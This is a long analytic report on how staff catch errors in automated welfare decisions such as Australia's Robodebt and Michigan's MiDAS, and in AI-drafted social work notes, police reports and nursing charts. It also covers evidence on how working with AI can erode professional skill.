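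Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the invented rules, someone who secretly earned $300 every other fortnight would have been overpaid $75 in each of those fortnights, but their average of $150 would show no debt.

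Before the scheme started, the department had a clear warning against using averages in place of manual checks. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the debts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, so the figure does not mean that 95 percent of the debts were false.

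### What compliance officers had checked

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but previously a mismatch only started a review. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If they could not resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. Officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the recipient's income had been regular.

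This was formal oversight, backed by a legal power to demand records from employers. A phone call to the student in the example would probably have settled her case.

Robodebt shifted the work of checking debts to recipients, who now had to disprove them. The department could ask about earnings from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to ask a former boss for records and reveal that they had claimed benefits. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push recipients online, and it told compliance officers to direct them there too.

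In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people responded to the letters, and letters about old claims often went to old addresses. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

Taking officers out also removed a limit on how many cases the department could pursue. The first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. When officers did the reviews, their slow pace had forced the department to choose the cases most likely to involve a real overpayment. That selection must have left some overpayments uncollected, but the inquiry thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the money.

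The department saved less labour than it expected. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

### Warnings that management did not act on

Allegheny's hotline workers could screen in a family regardless of its score. Centrelink staff could often see that a debt made no sense, but only after the software had issued it. Their main way of protecting other recipients was to tell someone with the authority to change the system.

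In early 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with wrong debts. Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, emailed staff to say that it had not changed how it assessed income or recovered debts. Colleen Taylor, a long-serving frontline employee, knew this was untrue. The Canberra Times reports that she wrote back that Campbell was "being misled". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says Taylor described "a very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months. She could see the change because she had worked under the earlier procedure, which a temporary worker who joined in 2017 would not have known.

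Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions at Centrelink until 2017, told the inquiry that the basis for the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". The explanation he was used to seeing from the debt team was missing. *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* (Bannister) reports that when staff raised concerns, they were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. This was true in a narrow sense, since the software was averaging incomes as its designers had meant it to.

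Other staff wrote to the inquiry anonymously because they feared repercussions. They said that frontline workers and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). A court had since ruled against the scheme, so hindsight may have made some of them more certain than they were at the time. Taylor's email is stronger evidence because she sent it while the department was still defending Robodebt.

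The department had both the knowledge and people willing to speak up. An official taskforce later found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of these breaches, including creating a culture that kept staff from properly raising problems, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

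The inquiry recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff on new programmes, and a process for managers to review and respond to the staff's feedback. It also recommended that senior officials spend some time in frontline jobs. According to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

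### Other causes of the false debts

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm" that Robodebt did. The harm had other causes too, and keeping staff would not have prevented it by itself.

In 2015, the department ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases, but if a recipient did not respond, they, like the software, relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt. The earlier officers had protected recipients because they were instructed to gather evidence first. An officer instructed to average the income of anyone who doesn't reply will produce much the same debts as the software, but more slowly.

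The scheme also had a more basic legal defect. Under a law that depended on actual fortnightly income, an average could not prove a debt, whether staff or a computer calculated it. Government lawyers had raised this in 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely stating that the way the department assessed income would not change. With an honest proposal, ministers would have had to drop the plan or ask parliament to change the law.

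Separately, reversing the burden of proof left people with debts because they had lost a payslip or not opened a letter. Even a careful officer might have struggled to help someone who never knew that the department was asking questions. Haste caused further errors, such as counting the same earnings twice because the software failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

Later formal checks did not make up for the missing officers. The appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited this report against their critics. In 2018 a law firm's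 draft advice said that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

The government stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it could not support them and just before the Federal Court declared the same. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. It did so because the method was unlawful, and some of the people did owe money, so these figures are not a count of false debts. A full obedience comparison would need everyone's actual fortnightly earnings, and the department had stopped collecting them.

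### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Michigan, people faced a more serious accusation, that of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in 2013, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project to help unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

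Michigan built its system when the state was short of money. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Like the Australian government, the state had a strong financial reason to look for overpayments.

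Government Technology reports that MiDAS operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, and that its fraud findings covered cases from as far back as 2007. The accused had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) adds that the state's auditor found that many people never received notice of the accusation, and that only 8 percent of the fraud findings survived an appeal.

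Successful appeals alone can't give the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the state's own review had a similar result, finding that 93 percent of the fraud findings it examined were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Associated Press (2017) gives 93 percent as the error rate for cases in which the computer made the decision, though people sometimes apply it more loosely to all 53,633 cases MiDAS flagged. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period without human backup, which implies about 21,500 fraud findings at that error rate.

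The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. These had a lower but still significant error rate. This is the closest comparison in either country of the same system with and without people. It suggests that staff caught some errors but let many others through. However, staff did not see a random sample of cases, so theirs may have been easier to get right. "Some human involvement" might also mean anything from a full investigation to a quick approval.

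In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings. An audit the following April found that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People who don't understand an accusation cannot easily point out a mistake in it, even to a sympathetic caseworker.

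People the system had wrongly accused waited much longer for compensation, which came in a legal settlement after nearly nine years. In a letter to the state's auditor, the agency's director, Dale (2023), acknowledged the 93 percent error rate and described a $78 million replacement system begun in 2022.

### Where the discretion went

Automation did not remove discretion from either agency. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, explain where it goes, by distinguishing three kinds of public agency:

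| Kind of agency | Who or what decides an ordinary case | Where most of the discretion lies |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who deals with the client | With that official |
| Screen-level | An official working through forms and software that structure the decision | Shared between the official and whoever designed the software |
| System-level | The software | With system analysts, software designers and the managers who instruct them |

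Lipsky's welfare offices were street-level bureaucracies. Allegheny's hotline is closer to a screen-level one, because a screener still decides after looking at a score. Robodebt and MiDAS were system-level. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) call the older way of working "unit production", meaning that a person used judgement on each case.

Robodebt's designers decided that an employer's yearly total outweighed what a recipient had declared every fortnight. They also decided how to treat people who did not reply, and whether to charge them a penalty. These rules applied to everybody, although a compliance officer might have decided differently for a student, a seasonal worker and a person in hospital. The designers did not consult welfare organisations or test the screens on the public before the launch.

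Removing staff checks allows a mistake to spread further. An officer who handled 200 files a year and wrongly averaged the income in all of them would create at most 200 bad debts, and a colleague might notice that her results looked odd. When the system's designers made the same mistake, it affected hundreds of thousands of people, and there were no differing results to raise suspicion.

In Robodebt, the managers above the system designers mattered at least as much as the designers, whom Bovens and Zouridis put at the centre, because the averaging rule would have produced the same debts even if a programmer had coded it perfectly. The idea came from the department's compliance branch, which was under pressure to do more reviews, and ministers wanted savings. Senior officials decided what to tell Cabinet about averaging.

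### Rotterdam's caseworkers and their dashboard

Rotterdam kept its caseworkers when it brought in new software. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 dissertation, examines the "work coaches" who help the city's unemployed benefit recipients find jobs. The research included 34 interviews and about nine hours of observation in autumn 2021, while the department was introducing a data dashboard. The dashboard showed coaches which clients they had not seen recently and which records were incomplete, and helped them match people with vacancies.

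The contrast with Robodebt is imperfect because the dashboard did not calculate debts or accuse anyone of fraud, and coaches could still decide what their clients needed. But the case shows how software can use up the time staff need for their clients even when it makes no decisions.

Coaches had about 120 clients each and thought 80 would be manageable. They estimated that dashboard work took up 70 to 80 percent of their time and personal contact the rest. Every week they received a list of missing data. To avoid appearing on it, some used the first meeting with a new client to fill in the required fields and waited until the second to get to know the person. One experienced coach admitted to entering data just to avoid questions from a manager. A complete record therefore might not mean that a coach knew the client well.

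Kersing found that coaches divided roughly into "client coaches", who saw personal contact as the core of the job, and "caseload managers", who liked having an overview and planning their work. The dashboard suited the caseload managers. Some client coaches resisted it by keeping unofficial lists or putting off data entry. These coaches might well be the most likely to notice when a record doesn't fit the person, but the new system gave them less influence.

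The dashboard also changed coaches' relations with colleagues who worked mainly at screens. Managers had previously handed out cases, but coaches now ran their own caseloads while quality officers monitored the data. Everyone could compare results. Some called this healthy competition, but one coach said it felt like a battle. Another admitted concentrating on clients who were likely to make progress. A coach who trained colleagues secretly checked a quality officer's work, which duplicated effort but could also have caught mistakes.

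Unlike Centrelink's staff, Rotterdam's coaches had a working way to get the software changed. A former work coach led the project, and each team could pass on requests through a colleague called a key-user. But the data team made a change only if it would help all the teams. Specialist teams for asylum seekers, former prisoners and people with several serious problems were in the minority, so they could not get the dashboard adapted to their clients. The project leader eventually left these teams out of the project.

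Another Rotterdam tool was closer to Robodebt in purpose. From 2018 to 2021, the city used a risk algorithm to choose which benefit recipients to reassess for possible fraud. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the algorithm's results could be biased, and journalists found in 2023 that it had disproportionately selected young single mothers. A high score led to an investigation instead of an automatic debt, so staff had a chance to find that the person had done nothing wrong.

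However, an investigation can itself do harm. In December 2021 a benefit recipient, Mrs Ceylan, told a council committee that municipal employees came into people's homes in groups of three and searched everything, including the laundry basket. She did not say that the algorithm had chosen the homes. But if the algorithm flags an innocent mother for investigation, even a fair-minded investigator can clear her only after the search has begun.

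## Staff who check AI-written case notes, police reports and charts

A Robodebt notice contained one main claim, that a person owed a certain sum, and a caseworker with the right payslips could check it. When a language model drafts the record of a home visit, the caseworker has to check dozens of claims. For many of them, her only evidence is her memory of the conversation.

Missing facts are harder to notice than false ones. In an invented example, a social worker visits a woman in her eighties, who mentions while making tea that her son now looks after her bank card. The AI summary covers her mobility, medication and meals accurately but leaves out the bank card. The social worker will notice the gap only if she remembers the remark, and she may have visited three more people by the time she opens the draft. If the summary had wrongly stated that the woman had fallen twice, the social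 worker would have had a sentence to question.

A summary leaves out most of what people said, so staff who check one have to judge whether it left out the right things. A transcript should contain every word, and they can compare it with the recording line by line. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* presents three scholars' view that an "ambient scribe", a tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes, functions more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer.

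Language models can also add things. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools infer what people said when the audio is poor or contains long silences. The text then reads smoothly, so the worker sees no gap that would prompt her to check it.

### Case notes in social work

Dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record a social care assessment, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). One tool was in use in 85 local authorities by February 2026 (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice?*). The social worker reads the summary, edits it and copies it into the council's case management system. The tools' designers intend her to sign off the summary before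 it goes any further.

The best evidence on how staff check AI drafts comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and society. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Some staff spent an hour checking a draft, while others skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the system, according to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that specialises in social care law.

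Checking caught at least one serious error. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose tool had indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had "at no point" talked about suicide. In other cases, staff signed off drafts that put wrong names, or someone's remarks about their cat, on a child's file. The tools also mistranscribed accents and dialects, and produced notes in a formal, clinical style that several social workers found less person-centred.

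A fully obedient social worker would have signed every draft unchanged, and the false report of suicidal thoughts would have gone into the record. A doctor or judge who read it later would probably have taken it for the social worker's own observation. The 39 interviews can't show how often that would happen, because the researchers asked people about their experience and did not compare a sample of notes with the recordings. The errors people described were mostly things a tool had added or garbled, but workers couldn't have told interviewers about omissions they hadn't noticed.

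Some social workers used the tools in ways that probably make errors easier to catch. They recorded the meeting but wrote the report themselves, or recorded nothing and dictated their own notes into the tool afterwards. A worker who dictates decides what mattered before the software drafts anything. Others used the tools mainly for meetings with fellow professionals, partly because some clients had bad memories of being recorded by the police. Some councils banned the tools from safeguarding work and statutory assessments, while others allowed them there if the worker reviewed the text and the client consented. In many places, frontline staff had to decide when the tools were safe to use.

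Many of the same workers liked the tools very much. One said, "I can't imagine doing my job without it," and another no longer turned on a laptop at weekends. Some said they could clear backlogs, prepare court documents or pay more attention to the person in front of them. Neurodivergent and disabled staff sometimes found the tools transformative. Several thought the tools recorded things they might otherwise have forgotten. That is a fair reason not to judge AI summaries against a perfect record, since tired people writing up a visit from memory at midnight also omit things.

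Longer case notes are not always better. In the Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, a government workload group warned that social workers already spent more time than necessary on recording because they recorded too much.

A pilot in Swindon council's adult social care service cut administrative time by 63 percent, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours. The department does not state how many workers or assessments the pilot covered, or who measured the times.

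The assessment conversation also got shorter, from an hour and a half to 30 minutes, perhaps because staff no longer had to stop and type. But that gives the woman in the example an hour less to mention her bank card, and staff can't recover a remark she never made by checking the notes.

Probation officers in England and Wales use a similar tool, Justice Transcribe, which is the subject of the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*. The audit office estimates that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News. The estimate does not show how officers would use the time.

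Councils have measured little besides time. The Ada Lovelace researchers found almost no systematic evidence on how the tools affected the quality of decisions or clients' experience, and described councils' approach to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The Swindon figures don't include how much social workers changed the drafts, so the time saved could come from good drafts or from light checking.

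Lefley says the tools delete the original audio, which could settle a dispute about a note, within 30 days as standard. If a parent tells a family court months later that she never mentioned suicide, the judge cannot listen to the conversation. Lefley also worries that people will falsely dispute accurate notes because they know no recording exists. In criminal cases, by contrast, British police and prosecutors have stressed the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it.

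Drafts may not be kept. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who manage information, tells them to delete copies held elsewhere once a record has reached its final location. This protects privacy, since the files contain highly sensitive conversations, but it may leave only the signed version.

### Police reports from body camera audio

In the United States, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has sold a report-writing tool called Draft One since 2024. After an incident, the officer's camera uploads its recording, and a language model drafts the report's narrative from the audio, with bracketed prompts where the officer should add details. The officer fills these in, edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records system. Because the tool uses only the audio, the officer has to remember to add anything that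 happened silently, such as a suspect reaching towards his waistband.

In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police that they would not accept report narratives written with AI. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. In Heber City, Utah, a tool being tested produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. A police sergeant told the television station FOX 13 in late 2025 that the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Anyone reading the Utah report would notice the frog, but the extra officer is a more dangerous error because the sentence about him looks like the rest of the report.

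The sergeant still liked the technology and estimated that it saved him six to eight hours a week. But in a randomised trial published in 2024, Ian Adams and colleagues tested AI drafting with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized American police department, and detected no significant effect on how long reports took to write. The trial is stronger evidence than one sergeant's estimate, though it tested an early version of the technology in one department. It didn't measure how many errors officers corrected.

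The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not store its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said the company deliberately designed it that way to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Since January 2026, California law has required police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report.

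Unlike social workers, police usually keep a recording as evidence, in the form of body camera footage, so a defence lawyer can compare the report with it. But without the software's draft, she cannot tell whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer, and an officer whose testimony contradicts the report can blame the software.

In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 15 British police, 11 community representatives and four academics to rate the risks of 13 uses of AI in groups. Five groups rated AI transcription and translation of calls, statements and interviews. One called it low-risk, three medium-risk and one unacceptable. A medium rating meant that police should use the tool only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Three groups rated AI analysis and summaries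 of reports, and one chose low risk and two medium. The groups based their ratings on information sheets, and most participants already worked on racial bias or had been involved in efforts to reduce it, so the ratings do not show how the tools perform or what officers in general think of them.

### Nursing charts

American hospitals use two kinds of AI charting that need different checks. In the first, a nurse records a conversation with a patient on a smartphone. According to the American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* (2025), nurses were testing an app from Epic that picks out relevant details, such as a pain score, and enters them in the patient's record. The nurse then reviews and files the entries. In July 2026, Mount Sinai Medical Center became the first health system in Florida to launch Epic's version for hospital nurses (Pennic,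 *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*, 2026).

In the second kind, the software drafts a note at the end of the shift from the record, including vital signs, medication, orders and earlier notes, and the nurse edits and signs it. She can check this draft against the chart as well as her memory, but the chart may be long.

Epic reports that at Mercy, a large American health system, the average time per end-of-shift note fell from three and a half minutes to about 32 seconds. Someone reading 240 words a minute could read about 130 words in that time if they opened none of the records behind the draft. A nurse who has just spent 12 hours with the patient may not need to open them, but 32 seconds still leaves little time to think about what the draft is missing.

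Across all the organisations using the feature, the saving was much smaller, about one minute per note. For some nurses, that saved eight to ten minutes in a 12-hour shift, or just over 1 percent of their time. Mercy's nurses also completed more than three times as many notes fully and on time. This may matter more than the minutes saved, because even a hastily checked draft could help the next nurse if the alternative is a late note or none. Epic, which sells the software, gives no sample sizes and does not report how much nurses changed the drafts or whether hospitals keep the unedited versions.

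Epic also offers AI summaries for nurses to read. Epic's *Nurses save time and keep families connected using AI* reports that nurses at Riverside Health who used the summaries spent 10 to 20 percent less time reviewing notes and results than colleagues who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if the summaries did reduce review time, the nurses who used them also had fewer chances to come across a fact that a summary left out.

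There is more evidence about errors in doctors' notes than in nurses' charts. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*, on the nursing website Nurse.org, reports a warning from researchers at Columbia University's nursing school that AI scribes have fabricated diagnoses and physical examinations and have significantly higher error rates for Black patients. About 30 percent of physician practices use these tools. Nurses are legally responsible for verifying the AI-written notes they co-sign, according to the article. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and medicine, cite a comparison of six AI scribes, all of which made errors.

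The slides also describe how an error can spread. A scribe leaves out a symptom, and a doctor signs the note in five seconds between patients. The next AI summary draws on that note and presents the mistake as established history. Epic's end-of-shift notes also draw on earlier notes, so a nurse could check her draft against the chart, find that they agree, and sign a note that repeats the chart's mistake.

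A conversation between nurses can sometimes prevent this. University of Michigan Health-Sparrow in Lansing replaced conversations at some handovers with automated reports, according to National Nurses United's *Risky Business*. Jeff Breslin, a nurse there and a vice president of the union, said the reports sometimes lacked critical information (ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*). Documentation auditors at another Epic customer, Bryan Health in Nebraska, found AI-assisted notes clearer and more complete. But a note that an auditor considers complete can still omit something nobody charted, such as a pharmacy mix-up that delayed a dose by two hours, which the departing nurse would probably have mentioned.

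At some hospitals, by contrast, more people now read the notes. Nurses at WakeMed in North Carolina share AI-assisted notes with patients and their families. A daughter who spent the afternoon at the bedside might spot an omission that the nurse missed, although checking charts isn't a visitor's job.

The fictional nurse in Wells and Park's report has to check AI-generated orders as well as chart summaries. An error in an order could harm a patient sooner than one in a summary, because staff may act on the order straight away.

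### Chatbots and summaries in public offices

Benefits staff encounter language models in more than case notes. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, examined chatbots, transcription, policy summaries and eligibility tools in state and local government. It found that workers often had to correct the software's mistakes and do much of the work it was supposed to do. In a survey it cites, more than 75 percent of workers said that AI had added to their workload in at least one way. The survey covered workers in general, so the figure for benefits offices could differ.

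Staff can learn of these errors late, as happened with New York City's chatbot. When journalists asked it whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it said yes, although federal law prohibits this. An employer who got that answer would have had no reason to phone the city, and an official might have heard about it only when a worker complained. People are therefore quite likely to do exactly what a public chatbot says, because no member of staff reads its answers first.

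In an older case, Indiana switched from interviews with experienced caseworkers to online forms and a call centre, and denials of benefit applications rose by 50 percent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Indiana's system did not use a language model, but an agency that brings in a chatbot to reduce staffing could face the same problems.

A caseworker who doesn't speak a claimant's language cannot tell whether an AI translation of the claimant's letter is right. She can ask a bilingual colleague to check it, if the office has one with time to do it.

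Staff also use AI tools their employers may not know about. In a 2023 survey, mayors reported that 2 percent of cities were using AI. A year later, more than half of senior government workers in another survey said they regularly used it. The surveys covered different people, and adoption was growing fast, but the Roosevelt Institute thinks unofficial use may also explain part of the difference. If a worker pastes a policy into a chatbot her agency has not approved, any checking she does is informal.

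AI summaries now also reach officials at Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, found in a government transparency record that the service's caseworkers receive an AI summary with each referral, about 1,200 a month, and that nobody has published how accurate the summaries are. Caseworkers can check a summary against its source, which social workers checking notes of a conversation often cannot do. But caseworkers have to read the whole referral to find an omission, and the summary then saves them little time.

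Frontline workers do want help with long files. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at a large Canadian child welfare agency, which was concerned that some families stayed involved with it for too long. The researchers used language models to check whether case notes showed progress towards the goals in a family's plan. The models could identify progress and possible gaps in the work. They did not detect cases whose direction depended on a social worker's discretionary judgement, which was where practitioners most wanted support.

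The researchers used Llama 3.1, an older model that they could run locally to protect the families' privacy. Newer models might do better, but a model that reads only the notes cannot take into account what a worker never wrote down, such as why a mother's silence at a meeting worried her.

### A signature without time to read

In every workflow for notes, reports and charts described here, a person approves the text at the end. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for accuracy and tells staff to check the notes every time, soon enough for "a meaningful review". The written rules make this formal oversight, but the employer also has to set aside time for it.

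One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Suppose writing up a visit by hand takes two hours, skimming an AI draft takes ten minutes and checking it properly takes an hour. A social worker with one visit a day can check the draft properly and still finish an hour earlier than before. If her manager gives her two visits and allows ten minutes to read each draft, she has 20 minutes for two hours of proper checking. She can either skim the drafts or work another hour and 40 minutes in the evening. If she works the evening, most of her checking is informal oversight, even though she signs the box that the procedure requires.

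Managers may not notice the difference, because they tend to ask about time saved. One social worker recalled that team discussions were more often about "How much time has it saved you?" than about quality. The conscientious worker in the example would have to answer that it had saved her no time.

Responsibility still rests largely with the social worker. Social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, according to Ada Lovelace researchers quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, but they differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes a discussion in which participants debated whether detailed rules from the regulator might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own practice. When the first national guidance for social care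 in England appeared in November 2026, Isabelle Trowler, one of the government's chief social workers, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. But the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) is non-statutory, so it does not itself oblige a council to set aside time for reading.

A signature doesn't show how carefully someone read the draft. If a council keeps only the signed note, it can't tell whether the worker removed a false report of suicidal thoughts from the AI's draft or approved a good draft without reading it. An auditor who sampled the signed notes would find them accurate in either case and might conclude that the tool needs little checking.

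## What the arrangements depend on and how they fail

Most of the other agencies, like the councils that keep only signed notes, know little about how well their staff check AI outputs. The table compares the main cases in which staff encountered wrong outputs.

| Case | Who caught the errors | What the catch depended on | Record of the catch | Effect on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Screeners and supervisors, perhaps without realising it | Reading the family's records first | The decision, but not the fault | The fault lasted more than two years |
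| Bail court | A few judges | Weighing facts the tool lacked | The override, but not what a jailed person would have done if released | None known |
| Duke sepsis alerts | Doctors, with nurses' help | Nurses reading the chart, doctors knowing the patient | In the app | Duke changed the rules for phoning, not the model |
| Nevada emergency department | One nurse | Seeing a catheter, refusing an order, having a doctor nearby | None known | None known |
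| Dutch crime maps | Intelligence officers | Knowing the area and the police reports | Hidden in the final advice | Data scientists rejected the officers' suggestion |
| Facial recognition arrests | Often nobody until after the arrest | A detective looking for evidence of an alibi | Mostly the failures | None known |
| Robodebt | Frontline staff, after the debts had gone out | Remembering the earlier procedure | Emails and complaints | Averaging continued until November 2019 |
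| AI case notes | Social workers | Remembering the conversation, having time to read | Often only the signed note | None known |

The people who caught errors nearly always had information from outside the tool. Checks that reused the tool's information did badly, as when a detective put a lookalike suggested by the tool into a photo line-up.

Staff corrected individual cases, but hardly any of those corrections led to a better model. Allegheny and Duke made changes that staff wanted, mostly after someone had asked staff for their views in a survey or interview. The Dutch officers complained without being asked, and their complaints led to no changes.

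### Skill that survives the tool

Information from outside the tool helps only workers who know what it means. Hart had to understand why a dialysis catheter made fluids dangerous. Many of Allegheny's screeners learned to judge referrals before the county had a score, but their replacements will not have had that experience. An office could also lose this safeguard while its experienced staff are still there, if working with AI erodes their skill.

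The best-known evidence that this can happen concerns doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they pass a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors are usually judged by the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had been practising for almost 28 years on average, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 examinations after.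 The confidence interval for that six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

But the researchers had not randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed over those months. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation and other changes in patient mix could still explain the drop. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

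A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The percentages are the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

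| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the tool. After it was removed, they performed about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The experienced doctors hardly changed. The margin of error on their result allows for a small loss of skill, but probably not one as large as in Poland. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

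One possible reason for the difference is that the Polish doctors alternated between days with the tool and days without it, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. A doctor who had the tool's help yesterday may look a little less carefully today. In that case the Polish doctors lost attention rather than skill, and might have regained it quickly. This is a guess, since neither study tested it.

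Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study had only six doctors.

So loss of skill is a plausible danger, though the evidence is mixed. Caseworkers may be more exposed to it than these doctors, who still did the whole examination themselves when the AI was on. A caseworker whose tool summarises a family's history may stop reading the history, and then she gets no practice at the reading she would need to do if the summary were wrong.

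### Who will still be there

A safeguard that depends on a particular person also disappears when that person leaves. Turnover among American hospital nurses averaged 17.6 percent in 2025, according to national survey figures in Henry Ford Health's *Nurses Stay — and Thrive — Amid National Workforce Challenges* (2026). Henry Ford, a hospital system in Detroit, reported its own rate as 9.8 percent.

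Suppose one nurse on a ward knows which of a tool's alerts to distrust, and every nurse is equally likely to leave. The chance that she is still there after three years is about 56 percent at the national turnover rate and 73 percent at Henry Ford's. If three nurses know, the chance that at least one remains is about 91 percent even at the national rate, though she still has to be on shift when the alert comes. Real departures are less evenly spread. New recruits may leave sooner than veterans, in which case the veterans' knowledge will last longer than these figures suggest.

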